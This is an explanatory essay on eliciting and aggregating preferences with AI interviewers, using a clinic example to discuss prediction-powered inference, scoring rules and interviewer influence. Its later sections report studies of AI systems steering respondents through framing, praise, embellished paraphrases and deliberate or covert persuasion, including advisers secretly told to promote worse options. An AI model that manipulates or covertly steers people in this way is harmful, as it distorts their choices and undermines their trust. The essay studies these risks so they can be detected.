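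The study's design means GPT-5.4 can't have copied its answers from this survey, though it may have read older research on how people weigh money against a longer life. The results also describe a typical American. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about their attitudes. This changed many of its choices, but the new choices did not match the person's own noticeably better. The study is good evidence that a model can estimate what most people want in an unfamiliar choice, but it doesn't show that a model could work out what Chen wants.

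The clinic could use the same design on a small scale. It could have a model predict 20 patients' scores, store the predictions where nobody can change them, and only then interview the patients.

### Measuring the same preference in two ways

The clinic can also measure a utility by two methods and compare the results. The lottery method gave Ana a utility of 7 for "ask first". Suppose the clinic then uses the interviewing model to ask how much extra time she would spend on the phone with the clinic each month to get the policy she prefers. She would accept up to 20 minutes to have "never" instead of "ask first", and up to 30 minutes to have "ask first" instead of "always". If every minute counts equally, "ask first" is 30/50 of the way from "always" to "never", so its utility is 6.

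"Never" has the highest utilitarian sum under both methods. But if Ana's score is 6, "never" and "ask first" have the same Nash product, 120, so the clinic can't be sure of the result under the Nash rule.

The scores may differ because Ana dislikes gambling, which would make a guaranteed "ask first" look better to her next to a lottery than next to 20 minutes on the phone. Nash defined utility through choices between gambles, so a clinic that uses the Nash product has some reason to prefer the 7. A clinic that doesn't want Ana's attitude to risk to affect her influence might prefer the 6. Comparing the scores can't show which is right, but it gives the clinic a realistic idea of how uncertain Ana's score is.

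If both methods had given a 7, the clinic could be more confident that the number didn't come from a quirk of one question. The methods could still share an error, because both use hypothetical questions from the same model. If the model's description of "ask first" were poor in one question, it would probably be poor in the other too.

### Asking the person whether the scores are right

One check is to show Ana her scores and ask whether they represent her. She knows things about herself that no test covers, and she can object if the model has misunderstood her. However, people may approve of a description that doesn't predict what they would say.

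In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would represent their preferences about home energy use. GPT-5 used a survey to write a description of each person. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected their description, compared the agent's answers with their own in several scenarios, and helped improve the agent when it was wrong. Participants and their agents then responded separately to new scenarios.

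Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, and one somewhat agreed. The separate answers were less encouraging, because some agents took the same side as their person in every new scenario while others almost never did. The agents were most accurate when people agreed with one another, so a generic answer would often have been right. They never chose "neither", though some people did, and they were more likely than people to express strong support or opposition. On numerical questions, people's answers varied widely, but the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

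The errors also tended to go in one direction. In one scenario, the proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it, often because the person might need the car urgently. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only their own agent.

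Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen their agents give good answers, or had helped correct the bad ones. They may also have valued the agents more because they had helped build them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. The Barnum effect, in which people accept a general description as a personal one, as with horoscopes, may have contributed too. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. One had suggested that a tariff with cheaper and more expensive hours might stop people watching television all day. The agent's answer was instead that struggling households might find it hard to shift their electricity use, and the participant said it had captured everything they would want.

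With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that helping to build an agent caused the trust. Fell also points out that the later survey is an imperfect standard, because people's views on unfamiliar topics can change after the interview. Still, random changes of mind would not explain why the agents were so alike, or why they never answered "neither".

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) provides further evidence that people can miss errors in a record of their preferences. It draws on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for one they rejected. In its experiment, annotators comparing answers from language models did not detect swapped preferences. If the clinic showed Ana a 5 for "ask first" instead of a 7, she might well accept it and even explain why it was right.

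Ana's corrections are more useful than her approval. Her condition that the request must reach her in private led the clinic to consider a new version of the policy. Some participants in Fell's study also objected when their agents supported a special energy tariff for poorer households. The clinic could make approval more informative by showing Ana two unlabeled sets of scores, one inferred for her and one for a typical patient, and asking which is hers. If she can't tell, her approval of either set is very weak evidence that it reflects her preferences.

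### Finding the number that could change the decision

The clinic doesn't need every score to be accurate. If Chen's score for "always" should have been 10 instead of 5, the policy's total would rise from 11 to 16, still below the 17 for "never", and its Nash product would stay at zero. But a much smaller error could change the outcome. If Chen's score for "ask first" should have been 6 instead of 4, that policy's total would rise from 16 to 18, and the utilitarian sum would pick it instead of "never". An average error across the whole table wouldn't show which errors change the outcome.

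The same increase in Ana's or Ben's score for "ask first" would also change the result. The clinic should therefore consider how uncertain each score is as well as how much it matters. Ana's lottery and her answers about time on the phone gave 7 and 6, so a range of 6 to 8 seems reasonable for her. Nobody has interviewed Chen, so the range for Chen should be wider, perhaps 2 to 6. If the other scores stay the same, the two rules choose as follows:

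| Ana's score for "ask first" | Rule | Chen's score is 2 | Chen's score is 4 | Chen's score is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Utilitarian sum | Never | Never | Tie |
| 6 | Nash product | Never | Tie | Ask first |
| 7 | Utilitarian sum | Never | Never | Ask first |
| 7 | Nash product | Never | Ask first | Ask first |
| 8 | Utilitarian sum | Never | Tie | Ask first |
| 8 | Nash product | Never | Ask first | Ask first |

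Varying the scores together matters because small errors can add up. If Ana's and Ben's scores for "ask first" were each 0.6 points too low, neither error alone would change which option has the highest utilitarian sum, but the two together would.

If the clinic has time for one more interview, it should try to reach Chen rather than speak to Ana again. Even if Ana confirmed her 7, each rule could still choose either policy, depending on Chen's score for "ask first". If the clinic learned that score and it was one of the three in the table, the remaining uncertainty about Ana's score could produce a tie but couldn't reverse either rule's choice.

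## Combining real answers with inferred ones

The clinic's policy will affect many more people than Ana, Ben and Chen. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and wants to know how much they value "ask first" on average. A language model has imputed a score for each patient from a form they filled in, but the clinic only has time to interview 100 of them. The imputed scores may all be wrong in the same direction, while the average from 100 interviews depends partly on whom the clinic happens to pick. Prediction-powered inference combines the imputed scores with the interviews.

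### Correcting an average

The clinic draws 100 patients at random and interviews them. It then has both a real and an imputed score for each of them, so it can calculate the model's average error:

corrected average = average imputed score for everyone + average of (real − imputed) among those interviewed

Suppose the 1,000 imputed scores average 6.2. For the 100 interviewed patients, the imputed average is 6.0 and the real average is 5.1, so the imputed scores are 0.9 too high on average. The corrected average is 6.2 − 0.9 = 5.3.

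This is slightly higher than the 5.1 from the interviews alone. The model's scores for the interviewed patients averaged 0.2 points below its average for all patients, which suggests that the random draw picked people who like "ask first" a little less than most. The formula corrects for this by adding 0.2 points.

A model that always errs in the same direction does not bias the result. If the model had scored everyone 2 points higher, the overall average would be 8.2 and the average error −2.9, and the result would still be 5.3. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s under the name "difference estimator". The newer name, PPI, dates from 2023.

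To compare two policies, the clinic can ask each interviewed patient about both and use the answers to correct the model's estimate of the average gap between the two utilities. The precision of the result then depends on how well the model predicts gaps. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that a model can be much better or worse at predicting differences than at predicting the two scores separately.

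### How many interviews the model is worth

If the imputed scores have little to do with the real ones, adding them only adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduced a weight, λ, for the predictions. In the clinic's example:

corrected average = 5.1 + λ × (6.2 − 6.0)

A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between imputed and real scores. If both sets of scores vary equally from patient to patient, the best weight is r, so the estimate would be 5.14 at r = 0.2 and 5.26 at r = 0.8.

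With the best weight and a very large number of imputed scores, n interviews are as informative as a larger number of interviews without a model:

effective number of interviews = n / (1 − r²)

If imputed and real scores have a correlation of r, the imputed scores account for a share r² of the variance in real scores, and only the rest adds sampling error to the combined estimate. Suppose real scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average from 100 interviews then has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 2/√100 = 0.2. At r = 0.8, the model accounts for 64% of the variance. The remaining 36% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.2, so the standard error falls to 0.12. Without the model, the clinic would need 278 interviews to get the same standard error.

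| Correlation (r) | Variance explained | Value of 100 interviews, unlimited imputed scores | Value of 100 interviews, 1,000 patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 | 236 |

The last column uses Chen, Guo and Li's formula for a limited supply of imputed scores, because only 900 patients have an imputed score but no interview.

The digital twins in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.20 with real people, so twins like these would save the clinic about four interviews. But if the clinic gave them a weight of 1 and their scores varied as much as real ones, the estimate from its 100 interviews would be only as precise as one from 62 or 63 interviews without the twins.

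Gains in real surveys have been modest too. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, predicting answers from facts such as age, education and income. Conventional models trained on survey data made the samples as informative as ones about 7 to 12% larger on average, while the best language models added less than 3%. Health questions generally gained more than opinion questions, which is discouraging for a clinic asking for opinions about privacy.

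Language models compared better with conventional models when the conventional models had little data to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model has the most to offer when there are no earlier answers to train on, as with the clinic's question about AI assistants, although health ratings were among the easiest answers to predict.

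With very few interviews, the weight itself is hard to choose, because the clinic has to estimate r from the same interviews. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted method beats interviews alone only if r is above 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.10 for 100 interviews but 0.24 for 20, so a clinic with 20 interviews and a correlation of 0.2 should leave the model out.

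### Whom the clinic interviews

The correction assumes that the model's errors for interviewed patients are typical of its errors for everyone else. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions for the basic method: the interviewed people must be a random sample of the population, the model must not have learned from their answers, and the information it uses must be available for everyone.

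The first condition is the hardest to meet, because people can refuse. Suppose half the patients would refuse to talk to an AI interviewer, and the model overstates their scores by 2 points instead of 0.9. The true average is then about 4.8, but the clinic will keep getting an answer near 5.3 however many willing patients it interviews. Averaging the interviews without a model would not solve this. The clinic would do better to call back some of the people who refused, or to offer them a human interviewer.

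If the clinic deliberately interviews some groups more than others, it can correct for this by weighting each person's answers based on their known chance of selection. But weighting can't correct for leaving out people who had no chance of selection, such as relatives nobody can reach or patients who have not been born.

The second condition rules out using the same 100 interviews both to train the model and to measure its errors. The model would look more accurate on those patients than it is on the rest, and the clinic would overestimate the precision of its result. Adjusting a prompt until the model reproduces the interview answers could have the same effect. One solution is to divide the interviews into several batches and predict each batch with a model that has learned only from the others.

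### Right on average, wrong about Ana

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but not the individual scores behind it. Suppose the model gave Ana a 6 for "ask first" when her real score is 7. Subtracting 0.9 from every patient's score would put her at 5.1, almost twice as far from her real score.

It can also leave whole groups with the wrong scores. In this example, the model slightly underestimates how much younger patients like "ask first" and greatly overestimates how much older patients like it:

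| | Imputed average | After one correction for everyone | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 younger patients | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 older patients | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| All patients | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The overall average is now right, but the gap between the groups appears to be 0.4 points when it is really 2.6. Mozer shows that more interviews do not reduce this kind of error, because subtracting the same amount from both groups leaves the gap between them unchanged. The clinic would need a separate correction for each group, with enough interviews in both. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections based on very small groups are unstable.

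A corrected average is enough to estimate the utilitarian sum. For the Nash product, the clinic could impute and correct the logarithm of each patient's gain, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But a single patient who gains nothing makes the product zero, and a random sample of 100 out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing that patient.

### Predicted choices in Brazil

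An experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election shows how much predictions can add to a small sample. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the candidates' programs. Gudiño-Rosero published the study with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024 and included it in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

The researchers trained language models on the choices of a random sample of volunteers. The models then predicted the choices of some of the others from details such as age, education and political views. The researchers combined these predictions with the sample's real choices to calculate how often each policy won. With a sample of 5%, or about 13 people, the real choices alone explained about 30% of the variation in the policies' win rates among all 267 volunteers. With the predictions added, they explained about 75%. For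 a sample of 25%, the gain was only about 7 to 10 percentage points.

In a sample of 13 people, each policy appeared in only about a dozen choices, so even rough predictions could make the results more stable. But the researchers did not use interviews to correct the predictions, so any error the predictions shared carried over into the estimates. The study also measured success against the other volunteers, who were not a representative sample of Brazilians. And a policy's share of wins does not measure how strongly people prefer it.

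All six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, and the choices of college-educated people more accurately than those of people without a degree. These gaps remained even when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group. In an October 2026 thesis, Gudiño-Rosero concludes that one has to ask for whom a digital twin is accurate, as well as how accurate it is overall.

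The clinic has reason to interview more patients from groups whose scores the model predicts less accurately. If r is 0.8 for patients with a degree and 0.4 for those without, and real scores vary equally in both groups, equal numbers of interviews would give a less precise estimate for the second group. The clinic would need 233 interviews in that group to match the precision of 100 in the first.

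### Estimating first, weighing afterwards

If we skipped the table and asked a model to read all the interviews and score each policy for the whole group, the model would have to judge how good the policy is for each person and also decide how much each person counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a model does both at once.

In one experiment, three models scored 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, along with 55 rewrites of each plan that changed the presentation but not the content. For plans of medium or high quality, rewriting caused almost twice as much variance in scores for groups of eight as for groups of two. In one case, changing the order in which a plan discussed its three travelers raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5, although the model always gave the same score to the same text.

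When asked to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveler, Gemini gave different weights for different versions of the same plan. These changes explained only 2 to 7% of the variance, so most of this instability came from the satisfaction scores. But a small change in weight can decide a close case. If Ana valued "ask first" at 7.9 instead of 7, "never" would win the utilitarian sum by 17 to 16.9, but reducing her weight from a third to 32% would make "ask first" win.

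Zheng and colleagues fix the weights before giving the model any plan, then have it evaluate each plan for one traveler at a time. Their formula gives more weight to travelers whose needs are harder to meet. In their example, a plan satisfies three travelers at levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. It scores 0.72 with equal weights but 0.55 with theirs, because the least satisfied traveler's needs are the hardest to meet.

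A model trained on these scores wrote plans that did better on both group satisfaction and fairness than a model trained on a single overall judgment. But the system also used tools to check facts in the plans, so the test doesn't show how much the fixed weights contributed. Fixing the weights also doesn't make them fair. The better argument for separate steps is that people can see what they are disputing. If Ana objects that her 7 should be an 8, or Ben objects that Ana counts for too much, the clinic can answer that objection without reopening the other question.

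### Who chooses the rule

Even when the utilities are agreed and each person counts equally, someone has to choose the rule for combining them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether language models leave this choice to their users. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus received two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one. In 1,200 of the cases, the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian rule led to different options.

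When the request did not mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended one without asking the user in 93 to 98% of cases. When users said that the choice was theirs, the models made only one recommendation in 3,600 responses. They almost always explained what each rule would lead to and asked users which one they wanted. When users left the choice to the models, they always recommended a rule.

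The recommendation then depended on the model. In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. C has the larger sum, but D is better for the less satisfied person. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. Across all the cases based on real film ratings, Qwen picked the option with the larger sum 86% of the time, GPT 58% and Claude 41%. All three models applied both rules without error when told which one to use, so lack of skill does not explain the differences. The models also didn't follow a fixed policy of their own, since the recommendation changed in 8 to 20% of cases when Du repeated a request that didn't say who should choose.

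Du tested only pairs of people with numerical ratings, and the results might differ in a longer conversation about a real decision. Still, a clinic manager who pastes in the table and asks what to do would probably get one policy back without learning that another rule favors a different policy. The manager can avoid this by telling the model which rule to apply, or by using a spreadsheet.

Du's audit describes what models do, but it doesn't settle who should choose the rule. The people bound by the decision have the best claim to choose it, and they should do so before the scores are in. Once Ana sees the clinic's table, she has a reason to argue for the utilitarian sum, which picks "never", while Ben and Chen each do better under the Nash product, which picks "ask first". Before the interviews, none of them can be sure which rule will help them. If they can't agree, the clinic's managers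 could choose a rule and publish their reasons, since they will have to answer for the policy anyway. A model can still help with the choice by inventing cases in which the rules pick different options, so that everyone can see what they would be agreeing to.

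## How the interviewing model can change the preferences it measures

When the clinic interviews Ben, it assumes he already has a score for each policy and only has to report it. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet had a good chance of a small prize and the other had a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference as they answer.

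*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) draws on older survey research to explain how an interview can change the preferences it measures. People understand the question, recall some relevant considerations, weigh them and pick an answer. They tend to recall the considerations that are most recent and easiest to remember. Any interview changes which considerations those are, so even a careful interviewer will have some influence.

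### Helping, framing and pushing

The interviewing model helps Ben think when it asks what would change at work if the assistant always shared patients' messages. He has to come up with the considerations himself, and they could count for or against the policy. The model frames the question when it describes the policy as "keeping families informed" or as "passing on private messages". Both descriptions are accurate, but each draws attention to one side. The model pushes a view when it argues for a policy, for instance by telling Ben that well-informed relatives complain less.

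These can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Ben has given "always" a 6 and "ask first" a 5. The model then asks whether he has ever had to turn away a worried relative who only wanted to know if a patient was all right. Ben remembers a daughter who phoned four times in one afternoon, and says nobody should have to go through that. When the model asks for his scores again, he gives "always" a 9 and "ask first" a 6.5.

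The model made no argument and said nothing false, and the memory was Ben's own. But it could just as well have asked whether he had ever seen a family fall out over something a patient wanted to keep quiet, and his scores might have gone down. His 6.5 for "ask first" changes the result, because it raises that option's total from 16 to 17.5, above the 17 for "never". His 9 for "always" only raises that total from 11 to 14, which isn't enough to win.

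Asking Ben the opposite question too is one way to find out what happened. If he keeps his new scores, the first question probably reminded him of something he had overlooked. If they fall back to 6 and 5, it probably only shifted his attention briefly.

### Routes of influence

The order of questions can affect the reasons people give. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, supporters of tariffs who talked to an AI interviewer before choosing an answer on a scale were more likely to mention protecting jobs, while those who chose their answer first were more likely to mention domestic production. The order of the options may matter too, especially in voice interviews. Tirumala and colleagues note that people may favor the first or last option they hear, particularly in a long list. The clinic's interviewer should therefore vary the order in which it reads the policies.

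Examples can narrow what people think about. If the model explains "messages" by mentioning test results, Ana may score the policies with test results in mind and forget about appointments. Suggestions can have a larger effect. In the study by Blair and colleagues, several people changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions.

An interviewer's friendliness can also affect people's answers. In a small early study, Wuttke and colleagues compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students. The interviewers had instructions not to judge answers, but GPT-4 sometimes praised them, calling one definition of politics "quite insightful". The students more often made the mistake of suggesting possible answers. Praise like GPT-4's could teach Ben what kind of answer the interviewer seems to like. Tirumala and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to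 a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers.

Good interviewers often repeat an answer in their own words to check that they have understood it, but the paraphrase can also add something the person did not say. In a sample exchange from the study by Wuttke and colleagues, a respondent says that democracy in the West is less corrupt than in some other countries. The AI's paraphrase includes "less transparent elections elsewhere", although the respondent had not mentioned transparency. If Ben says relatives "get anxious" and the model replies that he finds their distress hard to bear, he may let the stronger version stand because correcting it seems fussy.

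People readily accept a chatbot's summary of their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,800 Americans. Some of them talked to a chatbot that sorted their answers into categories and asked whether it had chosen correctly. They confirmed 92 to 96% of the categories, depending on the question, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61 to 91%.

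Respondents know better than coders what they meant, which could explain part of the gap. But the coders put 10 to 40% of answers under "none of the above", while fewer than 5% of respondents chose that option. Barari and colleagues attribute this difference to acquiescence, a tendency to say yes. Their 2024 study used a chatbot with a model that was already old. A newer model would probably propose better categories, but people might be just as willing to accept its mistakes.

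Finally, the model may have leanings of its own. A model whose answers usually favor privacy might ask Ana for more detail whenever she mentions privacy and move on quickly when she mentions convenience. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models clearly moved people's opinions when the researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational chats. The estimate for those chats was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is some reassurance, but those models were giving information, and a model that chooses its follow-up questions could influence people in a different way.

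### Discovery or steering?

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users show that a changed answer can be hard to interpret. Many people who wished for more productivity named something outside work when the interviewer asked why they wanted it. An office worker in Colombia said that working more efficiently had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks".

On one reading, the interviewer's follow-up question revealed what these people really wanted, and productivity was a means to it. The worker's answer supports this reading because it described a particular Tuesday, a detail the question could not have supplied. The question also didn't lead everyone away from work, since doing better work was still the largest category of hopes in the final results.

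On the other reading, the interviewer steered them. Asking what productivity would make possible implies that people want it for the sake of something else. Someone who enjoys being good at their job has no obvious answer, and may mention family because that sounds respectable. Anthropic put each person's main hope in a single category, so an answer like this could move someone from "professional excellence" to "time freedom".

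The transcripts alone can't settle this, because both readings predict that people's answers will change. Anthropic could get better evidence by later asking the same people whether they would rather use AI to do the same work in fewer hours or more work in the same hours. If the interviewer discovered a real priority, people who ended up talking about family should mostly choose fewer hours. Anthropic could also leave out the follow-up question for a random half of the participants. If that half made the same choices as the others, the question probably changed how people described their wishes more than it changed the wishes themselves.

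### How far AI can move people when it tries

Most experiments on AI and opinion have tested deliberate persuasion, so they show what could happen in a badly designed interview, not what usually happens in a neutral one. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side, and its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

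More recent systems can be more persuasive than experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

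The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. But it still moved people by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limits. Keeping the interviewer's replies short would therefore reduce the clinic's risk but not remove it. The risk may be greatest when Ana asks what "ask first" would mean in practice and the model replies with several paragraphs. The clinic should write and check that explanation in advance.

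Covert influence in everyday use seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

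The covert chatbot's effect was small, but a biased interviewer at the clinic could have a larger one. The chatbot could try to influence users only after they brought up the policy, and they were free to talk about anything else. Ana has agreed to discuss only the clinic's policies, so a biased interviewer could try to influence her from the start.

A biased interviewer might also go unnoticed. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the study's journal version, preferences for worse options rose by up to 38 percentage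 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people with a biased adviser still called it helpful. The clinic therefore can't rely on people's impressions of the interviewer to detect bias. In the large German study by Wuttke and colleagues, people rated the AI interviewer as impartial, but they could not know how they would have answered different questions.

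### When the AI only asks questions

Austin and colleagues tested directly whether an AI interview changes people's answers. They randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different combinations of survey questions and AI interviews about immigration and tariffs. They told the AI interviewer not to ask leading questions and to ask at most three follow-ups, though it sometimes asked more.

People who talked to the AI before answering the survey question were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Talking to the AI first had no such effect on answers about tariffs. On the clinic's scale from 0 to 10, a 0.35-point shift would be about 0.6 points. If the interviews raised both Ana's and Ben's scores for "ask first" by that much, the option's total would be 17.2, just enough to beat "never".

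The experiment can't show that the AI's questions caused the shift. Before the survey question, these people also read an introduction that began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which may have encouraged more considered answers. There was also no group with a human interviewer, so we don't know whether a person asking similar questions would have had the same effect.

Other participants chose an answer first, explained it, and answered the same question again later in the survey. Some explained it to the AI interviewer, while others only answered a fixed question about why they held their view. The table compares both groups with people who answered twice without explaining anything.

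| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed their answer after the fixed question | 6 points | 3 points |
| Extra share who changed their answer after the AI interview | 13 points | 8 points |
| Move toward the extremes after the fixed question | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Move toward the extremes after the AI interview | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The AI interview made people more likely to change their answers, but on average their answers moved only very slightly toward the extremes of a seven-point scale. On immigration, the fixed question produced almost the same average shift, so having to give reasons may matter as much as whether an AI asks for them. However, the estimate for the fixed question was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

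Other direct evidence suggests small effects. In the study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, people's judgments showed no sign of having changed after the five-minute interviews. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared 90 people who had taken a 45-minute voice interview about work and employment policy with 91 who had not. The interview had no significant effect on most of the outcomes they measured a week later. But the people who took it felt more heard and said they had learned more about the topic, although the interviewer was only supposed to ask about their own views and experiences. This fits the idea that people work out their views as they talk. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

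Little of this research measures preference intensity. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closest, with an experiment in which an AI tried to make people more or less sure of their political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days and showed no sign of increasing it. But confidence is not the same as intensity, since Ana could become less sure that "never" is the best policy and still care just as much about keeping her father from finding out.

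### Checking an interviewer for bias

The clinic could write two versions of the interview, one that asks about the benefits of sharing first and one that asks about the risks first, and randomly assign patients to them. A clear difference between the average scores would show that the order matters. Small effects are hard to detect. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the clinic would need about 175 patients per version for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.6 points. The comparison would also miss any bias that both versions share, such as a misleading description of the policies.

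Recording scores before and after the follow-up questions would show how much each person's answers moved. Some people change their answers without any interview, so the clinic also needs a group that only answers twice, as in the experiment by Austin and colleagues. Asking for the first score can also influence later answers, because people may spend the rest of the interview defending it.

A related precaution is to ask some of the questions after the scoring. In the interview study reported in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), some participants answered four fixed follow-up questions after a set of dilemmas, so that those questions could not influence their decisions. The dilemmas could still have influenced the follow-up answers, but this would matter less to a clinic that mainly needs the scores.

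Using several models can reveal a bias that only one of them has, although models that agree may still share a bias. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Models that differ in deliberate persuasion might not differ as interviewers, but the finding is a good reason to check. The clinic should assign the models at random, because if one model interviewed all the patients and another all the nurses, a difference in scores could come from either the people or the models.

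Participants can also check the record themselves. In the early study by Wuttke and colleagues, people who spoke their answers could edit the transcription before sending it. The system built by Fulay and colleagues shows people its prediction of how much they support a policy and lets them correct it. These controls let people fix the errors they notice, but the results from Barari and colleagues suggest that many will approve a summary that doesn't quite match their views. It would be better to show Ben two summaries, one slightly stronger than the other, and ask which is closer to what he thinks, or to have him write his own before he sees the model's.

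A full transcript is also useful to people other than Ben. He is unlikely to object to the question about the worried relative, because it seemed reasonable and brought back a real memory, but a reviewer who read 20 interviews might notice that the model kept asking about worried relatives and never about family quarrels. In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, research assistants checked all the interviewers' questions and comments against the guidelines and found an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview.

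If Ben's scores have moved and nobody can tell why, the clinic can calculate the result with both the old and new scores. "Ask first" has the highest Nash product whether he gives it a 5 or a 6.5, so a clinic that uses the product doesn't need to ask him again. Under the utilitarian sum, "never" wins with the 5 and "ask first" wins with the 6.5, so the clinic should ask him again after a few weeks. Even then, some of the interviewer's influence could remain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

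## Exaggerating how much one cares

Ben can also shift his scores on purpose, whereas an interviewer may shift them by accident. Suppose he knows that the clinic will add up everyone's utilities. His true scores are 4 for "never", 5 for "ask first" and 6 for "always", but he can report anything from 0 to 10. If he reports 0, 5 and 10, "ask first" replaces "never" as the winner, and he gets a policy he values at 5 instead of 4. Suppose Chen has also turned up and reports 0, 4 and 10.

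| | Never (X) | Ask first (M) | Always (Y) | Winner | Winner's true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 17 | 16 | 11 | X | 17 |
| Ben exaggerates | 13 | 16 | 15 | M | 16 |
| Ben and Chen exaggerate | 10 | 16 | 20 | Y | 11 |

The utilitarian sum now picks the policy with the lowest true total. Ana can't stretch her scores in response, because her honest ones already run from 0 to 10. Even if she raised "ask first" to 10, its total would be only 19. Exaggeration takes influence away from the people who care most, because they already use the whole scale.

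Ben could even have made "always" win by himself. If he had given 0 to both other policies, "always" would have beaten "never" by 15 to 13. He doesn't need to know anyone else's scores to start exaggerating, because when scores are summed, giving 10 to his favorite and 0 to his least favorite can never make the result worse for him. He has to guess the others' scores only when he decides how to score "ask first".

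Under the Nash product, Ana is the one who gains by exaggerating. If she reports 5 instead of 7 for "ask first", its product drops from 140 to 100, and "never" wins with 120. She could also make "never" win by claiming that going without an assistant would be worth 3 to her. Ben can respond by scoring "never" at 0, which makes its product zero. But if Ana then scores "ask first" at 0 as well, every policy has a product of zero and the clinic goes without an assistant, which none of them wants. Exaggerating is therefore riskier under the product than under the sum.

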